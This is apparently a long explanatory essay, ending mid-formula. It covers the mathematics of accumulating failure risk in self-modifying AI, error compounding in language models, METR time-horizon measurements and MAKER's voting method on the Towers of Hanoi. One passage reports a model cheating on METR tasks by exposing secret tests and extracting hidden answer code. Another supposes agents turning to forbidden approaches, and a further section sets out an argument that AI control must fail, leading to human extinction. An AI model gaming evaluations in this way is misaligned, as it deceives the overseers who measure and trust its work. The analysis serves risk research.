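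Ordinary testing leaves a new risk with every change the program makes to itself. To show with 95% confidence that a change has less than a one-in-100-billion chance of causing a disaster, the program would need about 300 billion disaster-free trials, and the trials would have to resemble the situations it later meets. Jacob Steinhardt, whose work with Russ Tedrake supplied the drone's bound, replied that statistics can give extremely high confidence with far fewer samples. About 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with less than a 10^−100 chance of a larger error. But we can learn little about a disaster that happens once in a billion trials from an average known to within 0.01. Yudkowsky said he would accept a strong enough statistical guarantee if its assumptions were true, but he doubted that they would be.

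His own proposal also depends on its axioms describing the computer correctly and expressing the goals that the designers meant. He limits it to certain kinds of change, made at an early stage and inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. A proof about how code runs on a chip is much easier to trust than one about how people will react to the code.

The program also faces a mathematical obstacle. It can't know in advance everything its new version will prove, so it needs a general reason to believe that whatever the new version proves is true. *Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on the subject, describes this as the source of one agent's trust in the next. But by Löb's theorem, a system of axioms can prove "if these axioms prove X, then X is true" only for statements X that it already proves. A consistent program therefore can't prove in general that a successor with the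 same axioms is reliable. It could give each successor weaker axioms and prove those reliable, but then it would lose some reasoning power with every change.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds for part of this problem. They left open how a program that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to accept, as almost any program acting in the real world must. In the later discussion around *Seeking Collaborators*, a researcher reports losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because the results about probabilistic agents look strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

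### How fast the risk has to fall

Jonah Sinick, another contributor, pointed out that a new risk at every change does not by itself make failure likely. If the risks are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to 1/90, or about 1.1%.

These risks fall so fast that the tenth change carries a risk of one in 100 billion, the same level a constant risk would need to have over a billion changes. Sinick's sequence shows that a program could start with a much higher risk, but only if the risk falls to that level almost at once.

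Slower improvement can also be enough, though there is a limit to how slow it can be. Hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on make eventual failure certain, as before, while their squares do not. If the first risky change is change 2, a program with hazard 1/t at change t survives through change N with probability

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. With hazard 1/t², the chance of surviving change t is

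1 − 1/t² = (t − 1)/t × (t + 1)/t

The left-hand fractions multiply to 1/N as before. The right-hand fractions, 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (N + 1)/N, multiply to (N + 1)/2. The probability of surviving through change N is therefore (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches one half as N grows.

| Last change | Survival with hazard 1/t | Survival with hazard 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
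| 1 billion | One in a billion | 50.00000005% |

Both programs keep improving, and their hazards approach zero. Each time the number of changes doubles, the hazard falls by half in the 1/t program and by three quarters in the other. A program whose hazard follows a power of t has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls by more than half at each doubling, so the 1/t program is certain to fail eventually. Even above that threshold, the chance can be small. With hazards of 1/t^1.1, which fall by 53% at each doubling, it is about one in 20,000.

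The program with hazard 1/t² faces most of its risk at the start. If its developers supervise the first 100 changes and can undo any failure, it then has a 99% chance of surviving forever without supervision. With the same early supervision, the 1/t program has only a one-in-ten-million chance of reaching its billionth change.

### What would make the risk fall

Another contributor asked Sinick how the risks could fall if they were statistically independent. Independent risks can still fall. If someone throws a die with more sides each time, the chance of a one shrinks, though the throws are independent. But it is reasonable to ask what would make the program's risk shrink at each step. The same contributor granted that people or weaker AI systems might solve the program's problems for it over a long period, but found both the amount of help and the length of time implausible.

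Sinick answered by pointing to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows much more reliably. He expected an AI's goals to become more stable in a similar way. The comparison works better for errors that a system can recover from. An economy can shrink for a year and grow again, and its bad years give people a reason to change policy, but a program with corrupted goals has no such reason to restore the old ones.

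A more plausible cause is the program's own interest in avoiding damage. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any goal-directed system would be motivated to understand itself, because changes to itself last forever and some would stop it from meeting its goals. As the system becomes more capable, it should get better at spotting those changes, but it is also likely to become more complicated, which makes each change harder to check. Omohundro's argument gives the program a reason to be careful, but does little to settle whether its skill at checking changes will grow faster than the difficulty of checking them.

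It also matters when the risk falls. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky's default scenario is an AI that first improves itself haphazardly, with some drift in its values, and then becomes smart enough to guarantee that its changes preserve them. From then on its values are fixed and the risk is zero, but that may come too late. If the program makes 100 haphazard changes before then, each with a 1% risk of corrupting its goals, it has only a 37% chance of keeping the original ones. If it loses them, it will protect the corrupted goals as reliably as it would have protected the originals.

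### Balancing steps towards failure

Steinhardt proposed using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value, to get a lasting guarantee. A program might move towards failure with some changes and away from it with others, and survive for a very long time if these movements balanced in the right way. Benja Fallenstein helped him explain the idea by imagining a civilisation that controls some fraction of the universe's resources and is finished if that fraction ever reaches zero. For an AI, a measure of quality takes the place of the resources.

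Let X(t) be the program's quality after t changes. It lies between 0 and 1, reaches 0 only if the goals are corrupted, and then stays there. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected quality after the next change is at least as high as the present quality. The danger, 1 − X, then never rises in expectation, so it is a supermartingale like the climbing drone's score. By the same argument, the chance of ever failing is at most the starting danger, and the chance of surviving forever is therefore at least X(0). (X itself is a submartingale, as Steinhardt noted.)

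A program can make mistakes often and still be likely to survive forever. Suppose its danger starts at 1/16, and each change halves the danger with probability 2/3 or doubles it with probability 1/3. The program fails if the danger reaches 1, which happens only if the doublings ever outnumber the halvings by four. The expected danger never changes, since 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, so the program has at least a 15/16 chance, about 94%, of never failing. Because halvings are more common than doublings, it moves away from failure on average, as the climbing drone does.

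Fallenstein doubted that this got anyone closer to a solution, because it sounded like another way of saying that the program should have a positive chance of never failing. The objection is correct in that a suitable measure of quality exists exactly when the program has a positive chance of surviving forever. For any such program, one can define X as that chance, given everything that has happened so far, and this X meets all the conditions. Knowing that a suitable measure exists therefore requires already knowing that the program has a positive chance of surviving forever.

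Steinhardt replied that a restatement can suggest new approaches. A program could weigh the risk of an action against the expected gain in information, and act only if its total expected danger does not rise. Suppose the program has a 1% chance of ever failing, and a change would carry an immediate 0.1% risk but improve its checks enough to cut the later risk to 0.5%. The total would fall to about 0.6%, so the program could make the change. If the same change only made the program faster and left the later risk at 1%, the total would rise to about 1.1%, and the program would have to reject it.

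This is a reasonable rule, but the program needs accurate estimates of its danger to follow it. Yudkowsky asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, since a guarantee based on past tests can break whenever the program meets a new kind of situation. Some statistical methods allow the data to be dependent or to change over time, but they still need an assumption connecting the tests to later use. Estimation errors also add up. If the program underestimates the danger of each change by one in a million, its real expected danger can rise by that much every time, and the guarantee is worthless within a million changes. These errors would bring back the new risk at each step that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

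### The claim that control must fail

Remmelt Ellen and others go further and argue that no design could keep a self-sustaining AI safe in the long run. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. A self-sustaining AI maintains and replaces its own parts without people, and keeps changing as it learns.
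2. To control its effects, it has to detect them, predict where they will lead, compare them with its goals and correct them.
3. Each of these tasks has limits. Sensors miss things, and no program can fully predict code that it will learn from inputs it hasn't received. Some effects therefore always escape control.
4. Parts whose effects help them to survive and multiply become more common, whether or not anybody intended it. The escaped effects therefore push in a consistent direction.
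5. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people. They also need factories that can melt silicon at over 1,400°C. Over time, the AI changes its surroundings to suit machines, and people die out.

The argument depends on more than bad luck because its fourth step introduces selection. If the errors were random, corrections might cancel them as they arose, but selection keeps favouring the ones that spread.

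Extinction would be almost certain if, whatever had happened so far without disaster, the chance of disaster within some fixed period afterwards always stayed above a fixed positive level. Limits on control don't show that it would. A thermostat can keep a room warm while leaving the paths of almost all air molecules uncontrolled, because it only has to control the temperature. Ellen recognises that the outcome depends on whether more control is possible than is necessary. But the limits in the third step apply to complete control, and the argument doesn't include a figure for how much is necessary.

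Selection needs variation, and engineers can make some kinds of variation extremely rare. If a program checks each copy of its code with a 256-bit checksum (a short summary that changes when the code changes), a random error has about a one-in-10^77 chance of going undetected. Even if the program made a billion faulty copies a second for a billion years, the chance of missing even one would be less than one in 10^50.

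Checksums can show that code hasn't changed, but not that new code is good, so they don't help with changes the program makes on purpose. A program that learns has to make such changes. A contributor to the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* pointed out that almost any form of learning is self-modification. Another suggested freezing the parts of an AI that contain its goals and make its decisions, and letting only its beliefs change. The main difficulty, he noted, is that a goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs. A program told to protect people could keep that instruction unchanged for a thousand years while its idea of what counts as a person, or as protection, drifted. Ellen's argument is most plausible here, but it doesn't prove that the drift must continue or that no correction could keep up with it.

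The program could also make fewer changes as it runs out of worthwhile improvements. If it makes only finitely many, and its hardware is otherwise reliable, the total risk can stay below 100% even if the risk per change never falls. The patrol robot could likewise survive forever if it made only finitely many tours.

Over an infinite time, though, Ellen may well be right. Any machine of limited size will probably always have some chance of a breakdown that destroys all its safeguards at once. But the same is true of the charger that might catch fire, and the robot in that example lasted about 1,900 years on average. Ellen accepts that no machine will run forever and is concerned with what happens over hundreds of years, where the size of the risk matters a great deal. A 1% risk of disaster per year leaves less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 years, while a one-in-a-million risk leaves a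 99.95% chance. The argument doesn't show which risk is more realistic.

Ellen's weaker claim that nobody can guarantee the risk from such an AI stays below a stated limit is easier to defend. It seems right about what engineers can do today. It is a strong reason not to build such an AI, but it does not show that disaster is certain.

### How to tell whether the risk is falling fast enough

A clean record is weak evidence that a design is sound. Suppose a design is equally likely to be sound or to have a flaw that has a 10% chance of corrupting its goals at each change. After ten clean changes, the probability that it has the flaw drops from 50% to 26%. But if the flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals at each change, ten clean changes leave that probability at almost exactly 50%, and the flaw would still almost certainly corrupt the goals over a billion changes.

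Developers could learn more by letting programs fail where they can undo the damage. Suppose they run 1,000 programs in isolation and restore any program that fails, so that it can carry on from the same point. The two sequences above then predict these numbers of failures:

| Changes | Expected failures with hazard 1/t | Expected failures with hazard 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 200 | 691 | 5.0 |
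| 201 to 400 | 692 | 2.5 |
| 401 to 800 | 693 | 1.2 |

Each row covers twice as many changes as the one before. If the number of failures stays about the same from row to row, the risk is falling too slowly for the total risk to be finite. If the number of failures keeps shrinking by a fixed proportion, the total risk is finite.

Real programs may fail too rarely for such a count, so developers could separately measure how often a program proposes a harmful change and how often its checks miss one. They can measure the misses by planting harmful changes. If both rates fall in proportion to 1/t, neither improvement is enough alone, but together they can make the hazard fall in proportion to 1/t². This works only if the checks catch the program's own mistakes as often as they catch planted ones. A program that misunderstands its goals may propose a harmful change and approve it for the same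 reason, and then the hazard falls only as fast as the rate of harmful proposals.

No finite test can rule out a small constant risk on top of the falling one. If the hazard were 1/t² plus one in a million, the test above would produce only 0.7 extra failures on average, too few to notice. Over a billion changes, the extra risk would make failure practically certain. To trust the trend that far, developers would also need a reason to expect it to continue, such as a proof about the checking method, and evidence that the proof's assumptions hold on the actual machine.

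The requirement is much easier to meet when the number of changes is limited. If a program will make only 1,000 changes, a total risk of 1% allows a risk of about one in 100,000 per change. About 300,000 realistic, independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that. Current systems may involve even fewer steps. Willison (2026), writing about OpenAI's account of its own research, uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that help to train their successors. If each new model counts as one step, a company that trains ten successors with a 1% risk each faces a total risk of about 9.6%. It could reduce that risk by testing each model before using it to train the next, and would not need a guarantee that holds for a billion changes.

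## Long tasks given to language models: constant or falling failure rates

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every token brings a new chance of going wrong, long answers should almost always be wrong, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued on these grounds that such models are "doomed". Researchers can now check part of this argument using measurements of how often models complete long tasks, although these measurements record failed tasks rather than safety violations.

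### An error at every token

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, pictures all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each token leaves the smaller tree with probability e, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, the probability that an answer is correct drops below one half at 69 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. For an answer of 100,000 tokens to have an even chance of being correct, e would have to be about one in 144,000. Better training can reduce e, but halving it only doubles the length of answer that a model can produce with the same chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

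The argument assumes independence, meaning that the chance of an error is the same at every token whatever the model has already written. It also assumes that an answer that has left the tree of correct answers never returns to it. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't necessarily make a correct answer more likely. If e never fell below some fixed minimum, the chance of a correct answer would still shrink at least exponentially. Errors could also make further errors more likely. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a defender of LeCun who gives the example of a model that analyses a chess game and writes that the queen has been captured when she is still on the board. The model then continues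 as if the queen were gone. Human chess books rarely contain this kind of mistake, so the model is continuing a text unlike those it learned from, and it drifts further with each move.

The assumption that a model can never return to the tree is more questionable, and whether it holds depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 418, checks the multiplication and changes it to 408. If a correct answer can't contain any false statement, the model left the tree for good at "418", even though the user got the right number. If a correct answer only has to end with the right number, the model never left the tree, because it could still add a correction. Under this second definition, hardly any single token rules out a correct answer, so success depends largely on how often models notice their mistakes, which the formula doesn't cover.

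A commenter on the same post argued that models that reason in writing before answering are a counterexample to LeCun's argument, since they often state a wrong result and then revise it. The chance of a wrong answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's defender replied with a different version of the argument. If the model's choice of tokens differs even slightly from that of human writers, a typical text by the model is less probable, as a piece of human writing, than a typical human text of the same length. The ratio of the two probabilities shrinks like exp(−τn), where n is the length of the text and τ is a positive constant, so long texts take the model far from what it has seen. This is correct, but as the post's author answered, an unlikely text need not be wrong, since even a slight excess of semicolons would produce the same exponential decline.

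A checking program can also help a model recover from errors. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford website, Miranda (2026) considers models that work with a verifier, such as the program that checks proofs written in the formal language Lean. When the verifier rejects a step, the model can go back and try another. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state chain in which, at each step, a model on track goes off track with probability e and a model off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track then levels off at r/(e + r) instead of going to zero. With e = 1% and r = 20%, it levels off at about 95%, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

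Miranda reports no results from this test, so we don't yet know which formula describes real systems better. The quality of the verifier would matter a great deal. If it caught 99 errors in 100 and the rest were permanent, the success rate would still decline exponentially, but it would fall to 50% at about 6,900 steps instead of 69.

### Task length in human time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how often models complete tasks of different lengths. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so a model may finish a two-hour task much faster.

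According to METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, the collection holds about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For others it relies on estimates. Each model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that can be written as

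P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, and METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. Despite its name, the time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs or has to stay safe.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon method, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time horizons for 80% success were about one-fifth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a time horizon of 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%.

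### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a simpler curve fits these data about as well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he assumes a constant hazard, where the hazard is now the chance of failing the task during each minute of human time, given no failure before. The success rate is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

and h is a half-life, as for a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. A constant hazard would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

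This formula has only one number to fit for each model, so the 50% time horizon determines the 80% one, which should be 0.32 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that predicts 19 minutes, and the measured 15 minutes is within the margin of error. The formula didn't fit people well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts that they would complete about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

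Gus Hamilton then fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape parameter, k, determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, as for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.37 gives people a 22% success rate at 12 hours, in line with what METR had found.

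In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% time horizon:

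| Task length, in 50% time horizons | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.37 | METR's curve with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88% | 99.0% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 2.6% | 14% | 6% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 0.002% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

For a given 50% time horizon, an agent with a lower shape parameter does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. At four times the 50% time horizon, an agent with shape 0.6 succeeds more than three times as often as one with a constant hazard. At a tenth of that horizon, it fails 16% of the time, compared with 7% for the constant-hazard agent.

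Better models have longer time horizons because progress so far has cut the hazard by a similar factor at every point of a task. How quickly the hazard falls as a task goes on has hardly changed. This is why the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

### A hazard that falls too slowly

Under any Weibull curve, an agent's chance of survival approaches zero as the task gets longer, even if its hazard falls over time. The total hazard up to length t is 0.69 × (t/h)^k, which grows without limit for any positive k. As with the program that rewrites itself, a hazard that follows a power of t must fall by more than half each time t doubles to leave a chance of surviving forever. It falls by only 24% with a shape of 0.6, and by 35% with the human shape of 0.37.

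For very long tasks, the hazard in METR's curve approaches β/t, which halves each time t doubles. This rate of decline is on the borderline, but eventual failure is still certain. With β = 1, the value implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two time horizons, an agent gets through N stretches of length h, its 50% time horizon, with probability 1/(N + 1), the same as if its chances of failing in successive stretches were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

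However, all three formulas are built so that predicted success falls to zero as tasks get longer. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A success curve that levelled off at 1% would have a summable hazard and would fit the existing results about as well. The data therefore can't show whether success on ever longer tasks goes to zero.

The hazard also falls only within a single task. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours and a shape of 0.6 completes a single 16-hour task 20% of the time. It completes each of 16 unrelated one-hour tasks 74% of the time, but its chance of completing all of them is 0.8% if they are independent. With a constant hazard, the chance of completing all 16 hours of work would be 6% in either case. An agent that keeps taking on short jobs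 starts each one at the high early hazard, so its risk per job stays constant whatever the shape.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

METR's curve uses only whether each attempt passed, not when a failed attempt went wrong, so the hazard "in the second hour" comes from comparing one-hour tasks with different, two-hour tasks. A shape below 1 therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they settle into a task.

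Ord had warned in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce a falling hazard by itself. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's hazard is constant on every task. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks, 39% on three-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. Treated as a survival curve, these figures imply that 42% of attempts fail in the first hour but only 10% of the remaining ones fail in the fourth. The agent has not become more reliable. The hard tasks have mostly dropped out of the average. (Averages over possible faults in aircraft software behave in the same way.)

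METR's results are strong evidence of such a mix. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR keeps a running record of them, reports that GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every attempt had an even chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of tasks. So for tasks of this length, success depended mostly on which task GPT-5 got. On the third that it always failed, trying again or taking a vote among several tries would not have helped much.

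Errors in the measured task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual professionals' times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four. If some "four-hour" tasks really take one hour, agents will succeed on them more often than on true four-hour tasks, and the curve will look flatter than it is.

Odd failures on very short tasks also flatten the fitted curve. METR tried replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The curve no longer had to flatten to fit those failures, so the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the record was strictly better. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. A Weibull curve drawn through the two time horizons would have a shape parameter of about 0.5 before the change and nearly 0.8 after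 it.

The gap between people and models is uncertain for related reasons. The human curve averages over people of different ability, which flattens it even if each person has a constant hazard. METR (2026), a discussion of the method's limits by one of its creators, adds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. The lower shape parameter for people in these data is therefore only modest evidence that they are better than models at correcting themselves during a long job, though they may well be.

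An agent's failure rate might still fall as it works through a task. To find out, someone would have to run an agent many times on the same long task and record where each failed run went wrong.

### Why the 99% time horizon is unknown

A 50% success rate is far too low for much useful work, but estimates of the 99% time horizon depend almost entirely on which curve is used to extrapolate from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours, the 99% time horizon is about 104 seconds with a constant hazard, 73 seconds on METR's curve with β = 1, and six seconds on a Weibull curve with shape 0.6. Ord reports a larger gap between the curves fitted to the actual data, with the Weibull curve giving a 99% time horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does.

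Existing results don't clearly favor either curve. METR's curve fits slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. When METR tested how well various curves predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as most versions of METR's own. The best predictions came from a version that gives all models the same slope, so there may not be enough data to tell the slopes of individual models apart.

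METR estimates that measuring the 99% time horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, but its whole collection has only about 230. The estimate is statistically reasonable, because 300 independent tasks without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent would score 98% and seem to have no 99% time horizon.

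This uncertainty also affects forecasts. If time horizons double every seven months and the hazard is constant, models will reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the gap is about six years.

### Where the measurements stand

By early 2026, the best models had begun to exceed what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its record and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. In November, METR's *AI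 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

How well these results apply to ordinary work is also disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks inside those companies than one would expect from METR's figures, and that the gap is growing. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks. In visual computer use, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Applying the shapes and half-lives above to other kinds of work would require new measurements.

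### Failing a task and breaking a rule

An agent can fail one of METR's tasks without breaking any rule, by giving a wrong answer or running out of time, and it can also succeed by cheating. METR (2026) found such cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In some attempts, the model put hidden code that revealed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. A higher success rate could therefore mean that the model was more capable or that it cheated more.

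For the same reason, the falling hazard in METR's data is no evidence that the hazard of a safety violation falls during a task. The violation hazard could even rise as the failure hazard falls, for example if an agent that has run out of legitimate approaches becomes more willing to try forbidden ones. Violations could also be too rare to appear in the data. METR's evaluations include about 1,000 attempts per model, and even if none of them contained a serious violation, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% per attempt.

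Progress on long tasks can increase the total risk of a serious violation, because failing a task often ends the run and a better model works for longer before it fails. Suppose an agent has a constant one-in-1,000 chance of a serious violation for each hour's worth of human work it does. If it typically completes one hour's worth before it fails and stops, each assignment carries a risk of about 0.1%. If a better model has the same violation rate but typically completes 12 hours' worth, each assignment carries a risk of about 1.2%. To keep the risk per assignment at 0.1%, its developers would have to cut the violation rate by a factor of 12.

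## A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi: correcting errors by voting

By LeCun's formula, a language model that makes an error in one step out of 1,000 has practically no chance of getting a million steps right in a row. In November 2025, researchers reported that a system called MAKER had completed a million steps without an error, using a model with about that error rate. MAKER asked the model for each step at least three times and compared the answers before going on.

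The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Researchers at Apple had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero with more. A wrong move ruins the solution but harms nobody, so it counts as a failed task rather than a safety violation.

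### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system with three parts. First, MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. The next call starts from that position and contains no other history. Short answers are much easier to vote on. If the model made an error in 1% of moves, a vote among answers covering 1,000 moves each would hardly ever include one that was entirely right.

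Second, MAKER samples answers for each move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Third, it discards responses that show signs of error and generates new ones. These signs include a length of more than 750 tokens and a wrong format, such as a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. In one long response, the model assumed that it could move disk 2 while disk 1 was on top of it, then repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

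Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. They calculated that it needed a lead of k = 3 for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle; k = 3 is the right choice for any error rate between about one in 4,500 and one in 270. The run took at least 3.1 million calls, or about 800 million output tokens even if every response was as short as the 256-token example they print. It cost thousands of dollars less than it would have with the other proprietary models. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had made no errors and needed only one call per move.

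### The voting formula

Suppose the votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other. The last assumption is the worst case, because scattered wrong votes are less likely to build up a lead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Now swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k and has probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every way for the right answer to win has exactly one such mirror image, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. The vote almost surely ends, since 2k − 1 right votes in a row would end it from any position, and the two probabilities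 therefore add up to one. This gives

P(right answer wins) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues take the same formula from the gambler's ruin problem, which also described the climbing drone. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting all s steps right is this probability raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle:

| Required lead | Chance that the wrong answer wins a step, p = 0.99 | Chance of solving the puzzle, p = 0.99 | Chance of solving the puzzle, p = 0.999 |
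|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

With p = 0.99, a lead of 3 takes an average of 3.06 votes per step, and a lead of 4 takes 4.08. About one extra vote per step therefore raises the chance of solving the puzzle from 34% to 99%.

### Why long tasks need only a few more votes

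At p = 0.99, every extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely, so the task can be 99 times as long for the same total risk. If d is the permitted chance of failure and is small, the required lead is approximately

k = ln(s/d)/ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. With d = 5%, this gives a lead of 3 for 1,000 steps, 4 for the 20-disk puzzle and 6 for a billion steps. In the legend attached to the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which would take them about 585 billion years. A lead of 11 would be enough for that.

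The required lead depends much more on p. At p = 0.9, the 20-disk puzzle needs a lead of 8, which takes about ten votes per step. At p = 0.6, it needs a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step, and at p = 0.51, it needs a lead of 422 and about 21,000 votes per step.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, show that the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. In the tasks they construct, an agent commits to one step after another and never sees a later sign of a mistake. If the agent can sample answers for each step but not check them, the number of calls has to grow in proportion to n × log(n/δ), where n is the number of steps and δ the allowed chance of failure. A perfect checker removes the logarithm, because the agent can retry until the checker accepts an answer. At p = 0.99 this takes 1.01 calls per step on average, however long the task is. For the Towers of Hanoi,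 though, a perfect checker would have to know the right move, which would make the model unnecessary.

### A task without an end

Meyerson and colleagues consider only tasks with a fixed number of steps. The claims below about endless tasks are derived from their formula but do not appear in their paper.

With a fixed lead, the hazard is the same at every step and never zero, so a wrong answer almost surely wins eventually. At p = 0.99 and a lead of 4, this takes 96 million steps on average. But the system could require a larger lead as it goes on, so that the hazards have a finite sum. Suppose that at step t it requires a lead of

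k(t) = 2 + 2 × ln(t)/ln(99)

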